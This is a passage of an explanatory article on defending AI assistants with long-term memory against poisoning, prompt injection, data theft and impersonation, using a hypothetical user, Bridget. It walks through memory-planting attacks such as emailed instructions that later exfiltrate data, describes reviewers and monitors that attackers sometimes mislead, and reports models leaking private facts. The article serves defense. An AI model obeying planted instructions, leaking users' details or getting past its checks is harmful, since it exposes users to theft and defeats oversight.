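A person could catch some of these. In VerificAgent, another system in Lin and colleagues' survey, people review proposed memories before the agent may rely on them. That might suit a company with a few hundred important rules. But Bridget's assistant may save several notes a day, and by the second week she would probably approve them unread.

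### Recording where a memory came from

The false note about Bridget's accountant would be less dangerous if the software had stored it with its origin, an insurance brochure that she opened in September. The assistant could then use the note to answer questions about the brochure, but not as a reason to send her financial details anywhere. Lin and colleagues describe memory designs that attach a source, version, date and sensitivity level to every entry. Microsoft also wants memories to be stored with their source, and Copilot already logs each change so that a customer's security staff can investigate.

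Origin records also help with removing harmful memories. In one study that Lin and colleagues discuss, an agent had learned harmful procedures and built new ones on them. Removing the original procedures restored little of the agent's lost performance, while removing everything descended from them restored more, but not all of it.

Software that rewrites its memories can lose the record of where they came from. After a few months, a summary might record that Bridget copies her accountant in on money matters, as though she had said so herself. A trusted tool can also return an untrusted claim, and an attacker can plant several entries that seem to confirm one another. Lin and colleagues describe a proposed rule, TMA-NM, under which an entry keeps only the authority of its original source unless someone with more authority explicitly endorses it. The rule depends on the software identifying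 every source correctly.

Karunanidhi found that stronger penalties for untrusted sources could restore an agent's accuracy, but could also exclude correct information. For example, Bridget's real gas company would also email her if it changed banks, and an assistant that distrusts outside sources might disregard that email.

Developers can instead give the whole memory less authority over the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to load the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, which models follow more readily than other text. Researchers at Cisco showed that if a user approved installing malicious software in a project, it could rewrite those files. Claude Code then recommended unsafe ways of storing secret keys. Since version 2.1.50, Claude Code has kept users' memories out of the system prompt, which Cisco says significantly reduces the danger.

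The change doesn't stop anyone from editing the files. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts whoever is using the computer, including any program running under that person's account, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. So if an agent kept its notes on Bridget's laptop, malware there would still have permission to change them.

### Four defenses against Trojan Hippo

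Microsoft argues that software outside the model should enforce the limits on memory, because some inputs can make a model ignore its instructions. Piet and colleagues tested four defenses of this kind against their Trojan Hippo attack, in which a malicious email plants an instruction that later makes the assistant send out private information.

The simplest defense is to store only what the user typed, because the assistant's answers may repeat text from an email. A stricter one stops the assistant from saving anything for the rest of a session once it has looked in the inbox. Another limits each memory to 80 characters, so that a planted instruction should get cut off or split up. Malicious emails that had worked, in one sample, averaged more than five times that length.

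The last defense is information-flow control, which tracks untrusted material and restricts what the assistant can do after seeing it. The software marks a session as tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory. Any memory the assistant saves during a tainted session is also tainted, and the assistant can't send email until the session ends.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. A dash means the defense couldn't be applied reliably to that kind of memory.

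| Defense | List of saved facts | Mem0 | Search over past conversations | Full text of recent conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Store only the user's messages | — | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Save nothing after reading email | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 80-character limit | 85% | 20% | 30% | — |
| Information-flow control | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A rate of 5% is one success in 20 cases. The character limit did worst because attackers could write shorter instructions, and it gave no protection to the list of saved facts. With GPT-5 mini, the attack never succeeded against the other three defenses and succeeded 15% of the time against the character limit when the assistant searched past conversations.

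Piet and colleagues also prove that this attack can't defeat information-flow control. Suppose it did, and the assistant emailed Bridget's salary to a stranger.

1. The software allows email only in an untainted session, so the session must have been untainted.
2. The assistant saved the malicious instruction after reading the inbox, so that memory is tainted.
3. To follow the instruction, the assistant had to retrieve it, which taints the session.

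The session can't be both tainted and untainted, so the software must have blocked the email. The proof holds whether or not the model recognizes an attack, provided the software marks every untrusted source and controls every way of sending data out. It doesn't cover what the assistant tells its user, so a false memory could still make the assistant give Bridget the wrong phone number for her bank.

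The researchers used seven kinds of harmless task to measure how much each defense reduced the assistant's usefulness. Without a defense, the assistant that searched past conversations and ran on Gemini completed 99% of the tasks on average. When the software stored only the user's messages, the assistant's success at recalling its own earlier answers fell from 95% to 25%. It would probably have forgotten which plumbers it had recommended to Bridget, though she could remind it which one she had chosen. When the software saved nothing after the assistant read email, the assistant could not remember anything from a session involving the inbox.

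Information-flow control stopped the assistant from replying to an email it had just read, even when the user dictated the reply. It also stopped replies that used information from an earlier session involving the inbox. The other five of the seven kinds of task worked almost perfectly, so the average success rate was still 71%. To avoid hiding such failures, Piet and colleagues also report the harmonic mean, which falls to zero if any one score is zero, as it did here. The character limit did much less damage, with an average of 89% and no task below 70%, but it also protected users least.

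Information-flow control would stop jobs like Bridget's bill payments. Her assistant reads a bill in her inbox and then sends money, so a system that treated payments like emails would have blocked every payment, for the real bills as well as the false gas bill, until she stepped in.

The best choice depends on what someone uses the assistant for. Piet and colleagues found that for people who mostly want it to remember things, saving nothing after reading email offered the best compromise. For people who use it heavily for email, storing only the user's messages did better. The researchers had to guess how often people do each kind of task, because no company has published such data.

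Researchers had already used information-flow control against attacks that finish within one session. Piet and colleagues note that one such system, FIDES, stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard test. When an assistant has long-term memory, the software must also store the warning label with each memory. Otherwise a malicious instruction could come back in December looking like an ordinary note about Bridget.

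### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that restricts outgoing data in every conversation, whether or not the assistant has read anything suspicious. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*, reports that OpenAI first offered it to business customers in February and began extending it to personal accounts in June. Hidden instructions can still reach the model, but Lockdown Mode blocks the network requests an attacker would use to receive stolen data. The ability to send data out is the third condition in Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". Ordinary software enforces the block, so a model that has been tricked can't turn it off.

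This is more reliable than inspecting outgoing data for secrets. Meta's Sentinel inspected outgoing data for Muse, but NebuSec still got a user's memories past it. Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode but pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT can't fully stop a determined data thief without it.

The setting stops the assistant from accessing connected accounts live or changing anything in them. Bridget could no longer have her assistant search her inbox, look at her bank transactions or pay a bill. OpenAI intends the setting for people and organizations that handle sensitive data, and says most users don't need it (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection*). Someone like Bridget, who works at a dental practice and uses an assistant for household bills, is unlikely to turn it on, even though a thief would want her assistant's memory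 and her connected accounts.

Lockdown Mode also can't keep out someone who has stolen her login session, as infostealers have done with Claude accounts. For that, OpenAI released an Active Sessions page at the same time. It lists the devices signed in to an account, with their approximate locations, and lets the user sign them out. Signing out everywhere can take up to 30 minutes, which may be long enough to copy a year of memories. The list also leaves out sessions in other companies' apps.

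### How often hidden instructions still fool models

Most of these restrictions would be unnecessary if models never followed hidden instructions. AI companies test how well models resist them and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures from August 2026, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives those from October.

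| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | about 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | 0.01% | 2.87% |

In a direct attack, the user tries to override the model's rules. Bridget has no reason to attack her own assistant, so the figures for indirect attacks matter more to her. If the tests were comparable, about a quarter fewer of these attacks succeeded against the newer model.

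Anthropic's record on prompt injection has been uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and that Anthropic disclosed this quietly in the system card, under a reassuring headline. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the system card for Mythos 5's successor, released in September, showed improved resistance to indirect attacks.

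A success rate of 2.87% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0287, an attacker who sent Bridget ten emails would have about a 25% chance of success. The chance would be slightly above 50% with 24 emails and about 95% with 100.

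Real attempts aren't independent. A model that ignores an email once will probably ignore it the next day, so repeating one message gains the attacker less than the formula predicts. Changing the wording would work better, and a language model can write the variations. The attacker could also send one email to many people. At the same rate, an email read by 100,000 assistants would fool about 2,870 of them.

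TechRepublic cautions that these percentages don't measure the chance of a real breach. The assistant has to read the email, and the product may block what the model then tries to do. Companies can also keep n small. For example, if an email provider blocked a sender after the first detected attempt, the attacker would need a new address each time and wouldn't know which attempt was detected. The figures are still a good reason to prefer defenses such as information-flow control, which hold even when the model is fooled.

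### Giving the right fact to the right party

An assistant can also disclose too much when there is no attacker. Bridget's old address belongs on a loan application, but not in a message to someone who wants to buy her bicycle. Whether it's appropriate to share a fact depends on who receives it and why, an idea the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity. So it isn't enough to label each fact in memory as private or public.

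In 2025 Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues published CIMemories, a benchmark that tests whether models make this distinction. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes its design. The model's memory contains a detailed profile of each invented user, and the model has to do tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Labels show which facts would be inappropriate to share in each task. For example, it would be inappropriate to include medical history in a loan application.

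Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each request five times, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model revealed different facts on different runs. Telling models to protect privacy tended to make them share too little or too much. Bridget's assistant writes to companies and strangers for her all year, so it has many chances to make such mistakes.

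*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that the benchmark's public version lacks many of the labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of the benchmark's memories also make sense only alongside others. The researchers therefore preferred *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether memories from one part of a user's life leak into another and whether memories make a model too eager to agree with the user.

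*Privacy Collapse* found that harmless further training can make a model worse at keeping facts in their proper context. A model trained to be more helpful might, for example, mention a family's inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company could therefore weaken this protection while improving something else. Another benchmark, in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), concerns private information that the user never stated but that builds up across sessions. For example, an assistant might work out Bridget's high school from her old street, and no list of forbidden facts would include it.

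Developers can rely less on the model's judgment by limiting what it sees. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking which memories a given audience may receive before any enter the model's context. The model would then not have Bridget's old address when the assistant wrote to the bicycle buyer, so it couldn't reveal it. Lin and colleagues describe a related system, EP-Mem, in which users set the disclosure rules themselves and can make exceptions for particular people. Setting up those rules takes work, and a rule that is too strict would leave the assistant without something it needs, such as the address where the buyer should pick up the bicycle.

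These rules would also help against the dishonest booking service in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A service that needs to know a customer's name, a time and about a walnut allergy could get only those details, however it worded its replies.

### Encryption and confidential computing

Microsoft encrypts Copilot's stored memories, so someone who stole a disk or a backup would get scrambled data, as the LastPass hacker did with customers' passwords. Storage encryption does little against a thief who gets in through the running service, because the service decrypts records for anyone who passes its access checks.

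Companies also encrypt data as it travels over the internet, but the model still needs a readable copy while it works. Confidential computing protects that copy. The processor keeps the memory of one program or virtual machine encrypted, with a key that the rest of the computer can't read, and decrypts it only inside the chip. It can also give the user's device cryptographic evidence of which software is running, so the device can withhold data from any other software.

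This can keep out the company's own staff and whoever runs the data center. It might also have limited the damage from the escape flaws that Meta's engineers found before Muse's launch. Meta's promised version of Muse, with a key that only the user holds, has a similar purpose. One drawback is that a company that can't read users' data may not be able to restore it if they lose the key.

None of this stops an assistant from giving the data away. If a web page tricks Bridget's assistant into sending her mother's maiden name to a stranger, the assistant has permission to read the name, so the protected machine decrypts it as usual. The encrypted connection then carries it to the stranger. NebuSec's attack on Muse also took place inside the user's own virtual machine, where the data was already readable.

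Keeping the real details on the user's device gives more protection against such a trick. Lin and colleagues describe MemPrivacy, which replaces sensitive details with labels before text leaves the device and keeps the list for restoring them there. The model in the cloud might write a speech about "[relative's surname]", and Bridget's phone would fill in the name. A hijacked assistant in the cloud could send out only the label, unless the phone filled in the real name first. But because the model wouldn't see the name, it couldn't write the joke about her mother's maiden name that Bridget wanted.

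## Keeping proof of identity outside the assistant

Any protection for the memory can fail, so suppose an outsider has read everything in Bridget's assistant and can also give it orders. He still couldn't pass as her at a bank that didn't accept personal facts or emailed links as proof of identity, so the premise of acceptance would be false. If the bank relied instead on a device that the assistant can't operate, the premise of dependence would be false too.

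### How a passkey works

When Bridget creates a passkey for her bank, her phone generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the bank. Most passkeys use elliptic-curve cryptography, in which

Q = dG

Here d is the private key, a random number with about 2²⁵⁶ possible values. G is a fixed point on a curve that everyone uses, and Q is the public key. The phone can calculate Q from d in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to work back from Q to d on today's computers.

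Signing in takes five steps.

1. The bank sends Bridget's browser a challenge, a long random number it has never used before.
2. The browser passes the challenge to her phone, along with the address of the website she is actually visiting.
3. The phone looks for a passkey that belongs to that address. If it has one, it asks for her fingerprint, face or PIN.
4. The phone uses d to sign the challenge and the address, and returns the signature.
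5. The bank uses Q to check the signature. A signature that someone recorded yesterday fails, because yesterday's challenge was different.

The value of d doesn't depend on anything about Bridget's life, so an impostor who knows her dog's name, her street in Toledo and how she ends her emails is no closer to guessing it than someone who has never heard of her. Personal facts might help a thief who also had her phone, if her PIN were her mother's birthday.

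The address check also defeats fake websites, because the phone has no passkey for them. NIST does not class passwords, texted codes or authenticator app codes as phishing-resistant, since a user can type any of them into the wrong page. NIST requires phishing resistance at its highest level of assurance.

A passkey protects only the login. If Bridget uses hers to sign her assistant in to a website, the assistant then has the same live session it would have after any other login. A passkey kept in a password manager connected to the assistant may also give less protection than one that never leaves her phone, because one careless approval could let the assistant use it.

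### Recovering an account without personal facts or email

Suppose Bridget leaves her phone in a taxi and her bank offers to email her a link to get back into her account. An outsider who controls her assistant can request the same link and read it in her inbox. In the notation that Wang and colleagues used for password resets, the email link changes the bank's rule from X ⇐ K to X ⇐ K ∨ E, where X is access to the account, K is the passkey and E is access to her email. The outsider no longer needs the passkey, because either one is enough. A phone line that accepts the name of her childhood dog as proof of identity has the same effect.

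Other recovery methods keep the assistant out of it.

| Recovery method | Can someone who controls the assistant use it? | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emailed link | Yes, if the assistant can read the inbox | Depends on the email account |
| Security questions | Often | Many real users forget their answers |
| Second passkey on another device | No, unless the assistant can operate that device | The user must set it up in advance |
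| Saved codes on paper | No, unless the user has also typed or photographed them | Easy to lose |
| Trusted contact | Only by fooling the contact | The contact has to be careful and reachable |
| Repeat of the original identity check | Not with the memory alone | Slow, and open to forged documents |

NIST requires saved codes to be random and at least six digits long, and each code works only once. An impostor couldn't work them out from Bridget's conversations. But if she emails herself a backup copy, her assistant can find it in her email.

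Apple and Google both let users name a trusted contact who can help them get back into their accounts. Bridget would probably choose her sister. An outsider who had read the sisters' correspondence could then write to the sister in Bridget's style, say that she had lost her phone, and ask for the recovery code. The sister would be safer calling Bridget, perhaps at her desk at the dental practice, and giving her the code only after checking her voice and story.

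A company can also wait a few days before completing a recovery and warn the user in the meantime. An emailed warning isn't enough if the outsider can have the assistant delete it, so the company should notify the user's phone as well. Texts can reach the wrong person if someone has taken over the phone number, so NIST advises services to look for signs such as a recent SIM change before texting a code.

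Apple, Google and password managers can copy passkeys between a user's devices, which makes losing a phone matter less. But anyone who could recover the account that stores the copies might get all of them. Apple and Google therefore also require the passcode or PIN of one of the user's devices, or a similar secret, before they release the passkeys to a new device.

For Bridget, the most practical choice is probably a second passkey on a tablet at home and a sheet of codes in a drawer. That protects her only if the bank also turns off recovery by email. Banks have a reason to keep it on, because some customers will lose the phone, the tablet and the codes, and the bank will have to handle their calls.

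### Approving a payment on a separate device

A passkey at login wouldn't have stopped the payment of the false gas bill, because the assistant was already signed in. The bank could have used step-up authentication, sending Bridget's phone a request that showed where the $163 was going.

In a well-designed version, the bank takes the payee and amount from the payment order it received and shows them in its own app. Bridget might see "$163 to a new account ending 4471". When she approves, her phone signs those details, so changing the amount or the account afterward makes the signature invalid. EU law requires banks to tie the approval to the payee and amount. Secure Payment Confirmation, a method from the World Wide Web Consortium, does this with a passkey in the browser.

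The details must come from the bank, because an assistant that has accepted a false account number will show that number in its confirmation message, as the ElizaOS agents did. The assistant must also have no access to the device. Texted codes used to meet that condition fairly well, but ChatGPT can now read a user's Apple Messages through a plugin, so a code sent there may be no more separate from the assistant than one sent by email.

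A name check would make the false account easier to spot. Since October 2025, banks in the eurozone have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a customer approves a transfer. Britain's largest banks began doing this in 2020. If Bridget lived in Dublin and the outsider's account was in his own name, her banking app would warn her that the account didn't belong to the gas company. American banks have no general duty to run this check.

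All of this depends on her reading the screen. NIST used to accept logins in which the user compared a number on two devices and tapped to approve, but it dropped that method because people approved without comparing. In what NIST calls authentication fatigue attacks, an attacker sends repeated requests until the user approves one to make them stop. Under NIST's current rules, the user must transfer a code from one device to the other by typing or scanning it. That shows she is taking part, but she can still copy six digits without looking at the payee.

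### When people approve without reading

The best evidence of what happens when people must approve an agent's actions all day comes from software developers. Claude Code originally asked before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they're approving. Users approved 93% of requests according to figures Anthropic published in March, and 97% according to figures it published in August. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports 97.1% for Kiro, Amazon's coding tool.

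Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they evidently read at least some of them before deciding. Researchers would have to include a bad request deliberately to test whether people notice it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Software that automatically judged the same commands blocked 937, or 89%. The table shows the overlap, calculated from Anthropic's totals.

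| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 of the commands, or 89.6%, so the testers caught almost nothing that the software missed. Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

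Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with software, and the testers had nothing at stake. Bridget would probably do better than 13.6% with her own money. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to her, because if an assistant asks her about every bill, booking and email, she will learn that the answer is nearly always yes.

Some people stop their assistant from asking for permission. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission requests at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of Kiro sessions started with approvals off. Matt Robb similarly chose "always allow" for Facebook Marketplace.

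Bridget's bank would therefore do better to ask for her approval only rarely. It could pay the internet bill without asking if she has paid the same company a similar amount every month, and ask her when the gas company appears to have a new bank account.

### Automated checks and rules for dots

Software can take over much of the routine checking. In Anthropic's auto mode, a separate program checks each action against what the user wanted before Claude carries it out, and tries to block anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its paid plans, so it no longer concerns only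 programmers.

Two outside tests give different impressions of how well the check works. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in 72 scenarios, ran each ten times, and found that none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, when Anthropic's latest models ran without the check, so the result is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the check's effectiveness. Apollo Research tested the check more directly by inserting attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower.

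OpenAI uses a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands.

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* lists action review and approvals among the ways users control their dots. Users can also set Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. Bridget's instruction to ask about anything over $200 is the kind of rule people think of first, but the false gas bill was for less than that. A better rule would have the dot ask before sending money to an account she hasn't paid before.

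Even that rule could fail if the program applying it relied on the assistant's memory. If a false note recorded that Bridget had approved the gas company's new bank account, the assistant and the check might both accept it. The check should compare the account with the bank's own record of past payments, which the outsider can't edit by sending her an email.

### Signed payment mandates

A payment mandate is a set of terms that the user signs with a private key so that a shop or bank can check a purchase against them. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, argues that payment systems assume a person is present at checkout and have few ways to record what a user has allowed software to buy.

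Google introduced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. Forkast lists three types of mandate in it. An intent mandate sets out what the agent may buy while the user is away. A cart mandate covers one exact basket of goods and its price. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent is involved and whether the user was present.

Suppose Bridget's mother will need a shower chair after her hip operation. Bridget is at the front desk all day, so she has the assistant look for one.

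1. The assistant drafts the terms: one shower chair, at most $90 including delivery, to her mother's address, with the order placed by December 14.
2. Her phone displays the terms. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the phone signs them.
3. On Wednesday the assistant finds a chair for $68 plus $6 delivery. The shop signs a cart with those details.
4. The shop's software checks the cart against Bridget's terms and her signature.
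5. The card network and her bank learn that an agent is making the purchase under a signed mandate, and the bank approves the $74.

The mechanical part of the check amounts to

accept ⇐ valid signature ∧ total ≤ $90 ∧ date ≤ December 14 ∧ not already used

Software can test each of these conditions without relying on the assistant. Deciding whether the goods count as a shower chair takes some judgment, and no condition covers whether Bridget would be happy with the purchase.

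| What goes wrong | Does the mandate stop it? |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden text makes the assistant order $600 of gift cards | Yes |
| An outsider who knows Bridget's life story writes a mandate in her name | Yes, because he can't sign it |
| The assistant tries to use the mandate again in January | Yes |
| A shop charges $89 for a chair worth $45 | No |
| A fake shop takes $74 and sends nothing | No, unless the terms name trusted shops |
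| Hidden text changes the terms before Bridget signs | Only if she notices |

A signed limit reduces the amount an outsider can steal, but it doesn't guarantee that the seller is honest. The false gas bill would pass a mandate that allowed "household bills up to $200", but not one that allowed payment only to the gas company's existing account. She would also need a limit on the total, because ten false bills of $163 would each be under $200 but together cost her $1,630.

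Mandates are still at an early stage. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, from April 2026, says the transfer is meant to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. A new version, 0.2, added what the FIDO Alliance calls "Human Not Present" payments, which buying Bridget's shower chair would require. Mastercard announced its own open-source framework, Verifiable Intent, in March, according to Shopifreaks' *Google and Mastercard contribute agentic commerce standards to FIDO Alliance* (2026).

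The FIDO Alliance is using both as a starting point for a common specification, in a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. In October 2025, Visa also announced a Trusted Agent Protocol, which addresses the narrower problem of helping shops tell an approved shopping agent from an unknown bot. FIDO does not appear to have published a finished payment standard by early December 2026.

Shoppers may not be ready either. Forkast cites an April survey by Product.ai in which only 14% of consumers trusted AI to make purchases without direct verification. ChatGPT Wallet requires approval for each purchase, which suits the other 86% better, though frequent shoppers could develop approval fatigue.

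### Giving the agent its own identity

A bank can treat an assistant differently from its user only if it can tell them apart. When Bridget phones on behalf of the dentist she works for, the bank can tell that she isn't the dentist. But if an AI assistant signs in with Bridget's saved password, the bank can't tell it from Bridget.

Some of the technology for this already exists. A 2020 extension to OAuth lets an access token identify both the user and whoever is acting for them. A bank that received such a token could let the assistant read bills but not change Bridget's recovery email, and could block the assistant without locking her out. Its records would also show whether Bridget or the assistant took each action.

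Standards organizations are working on identity for AI agents, but none of this work yet obliges banks to recognize agents. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, published a white paper calling for agents to act under explicit delegation instead of impersonating users. NIST began an initiative on AI agent standards in early 2026 and asked for comments on how existing identity methods could apply to agents. A FIDO Alliance group, chaired by people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how to distinguish actions a user starts from those an agent starts.

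Companies that run agents already do some of this internally. OpenAI lists agent identity among the measures it uses for persistent agents. 1Password describes a customer who moved OpenClaw from a laptop to a dedicated computer, where it had its own email address and password account, much like a new employee.

Bridget could copy the email part of that without waiting for a standard. If her gas, electricity and internet bills went to an address that only the assistant used, it could pay them without access to her main inbox. It would then never see her sister's messages or the pharmacy's password reset links, so tricking it would no longer help an outsider reset her passwords. He could still send a false bill to the new address, so she would need the payment checks as well.

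### After a compromise

Suppose Bridget notices the $163 payment and suspects that someone has been manipulating her assistant. She can revoke most of the access she gave it, and the order in which she revokes it matters.

1. She stops the assistant. According to Xcelcor, a dot's profile has a Pause option, and its Activity view shows each step of a task, which may reveal what the outsider reached.
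2. She secures her email from a device she trusts, since malware on her laptop could capture the new password. She changes the password, signs out every session, and checks for forwarding rules and recovery addresses she doesn't recognize. Email comes first because other companies send their reset links there.
3. She removes the assistant's access to her email and bank. With a dot, she also clears the cloud browser's cookies.
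4. She calls the bank, which can block her card and try to recall the payment. Reporting quickly can also limit her liability.
5. She changes any other passwords the assistant could use, cancels open payment mandates, and deletes passkeys she didn't create.

The outsider may have left something in the assistant's memory, so Bridget should check it before reconnecting anything. That can be difficult. OpenAI says users cannot currently view, delete or directly modify a dot's individual memories. If she thought a dot had stored a false note about her gas company, her safest choice might be to delete the dot and start again.

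None of these steps affects a copy the outsider has already made. Some of what he took will lose its value over time. Last week's gas payment might help him answer a credit union's question tomorrow, but probably not in March. Her mother's maiden name, the street in Toledo and the name of her old dog will still be accurate in ten years, and she can't change them.

She can change what companies accept as proof of her identity. If a website requires security questions, she can replace the dog's name with a random string and keep it in her password manager. The answer then works as a second password, which she can change if it leaks. She can also freeze her credit file for free at the three big US credit bureaus. This makes it harder for someone with her details to borrow in her name, but doesn't protect accounts she already has.

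Her writing style is harder to replace. She could stop ending emails the way she usually does, but stylometry relies mostly on habits that people barely notice in their own writing. Even if she changed those habits, the outsider's imitation would still sound like the Bridget her sister has known for years, and her real emails would sound strange.

Her sister therefore needs a way to check that doesn't depend on how a message sounds. They could use a phone call or a code word agreed in person. The FBI recommended code words to families in 2024 as a defense against AI impersonation. If the word leaks, they can choose another, as long as they don't email it or mention it to an assistant.
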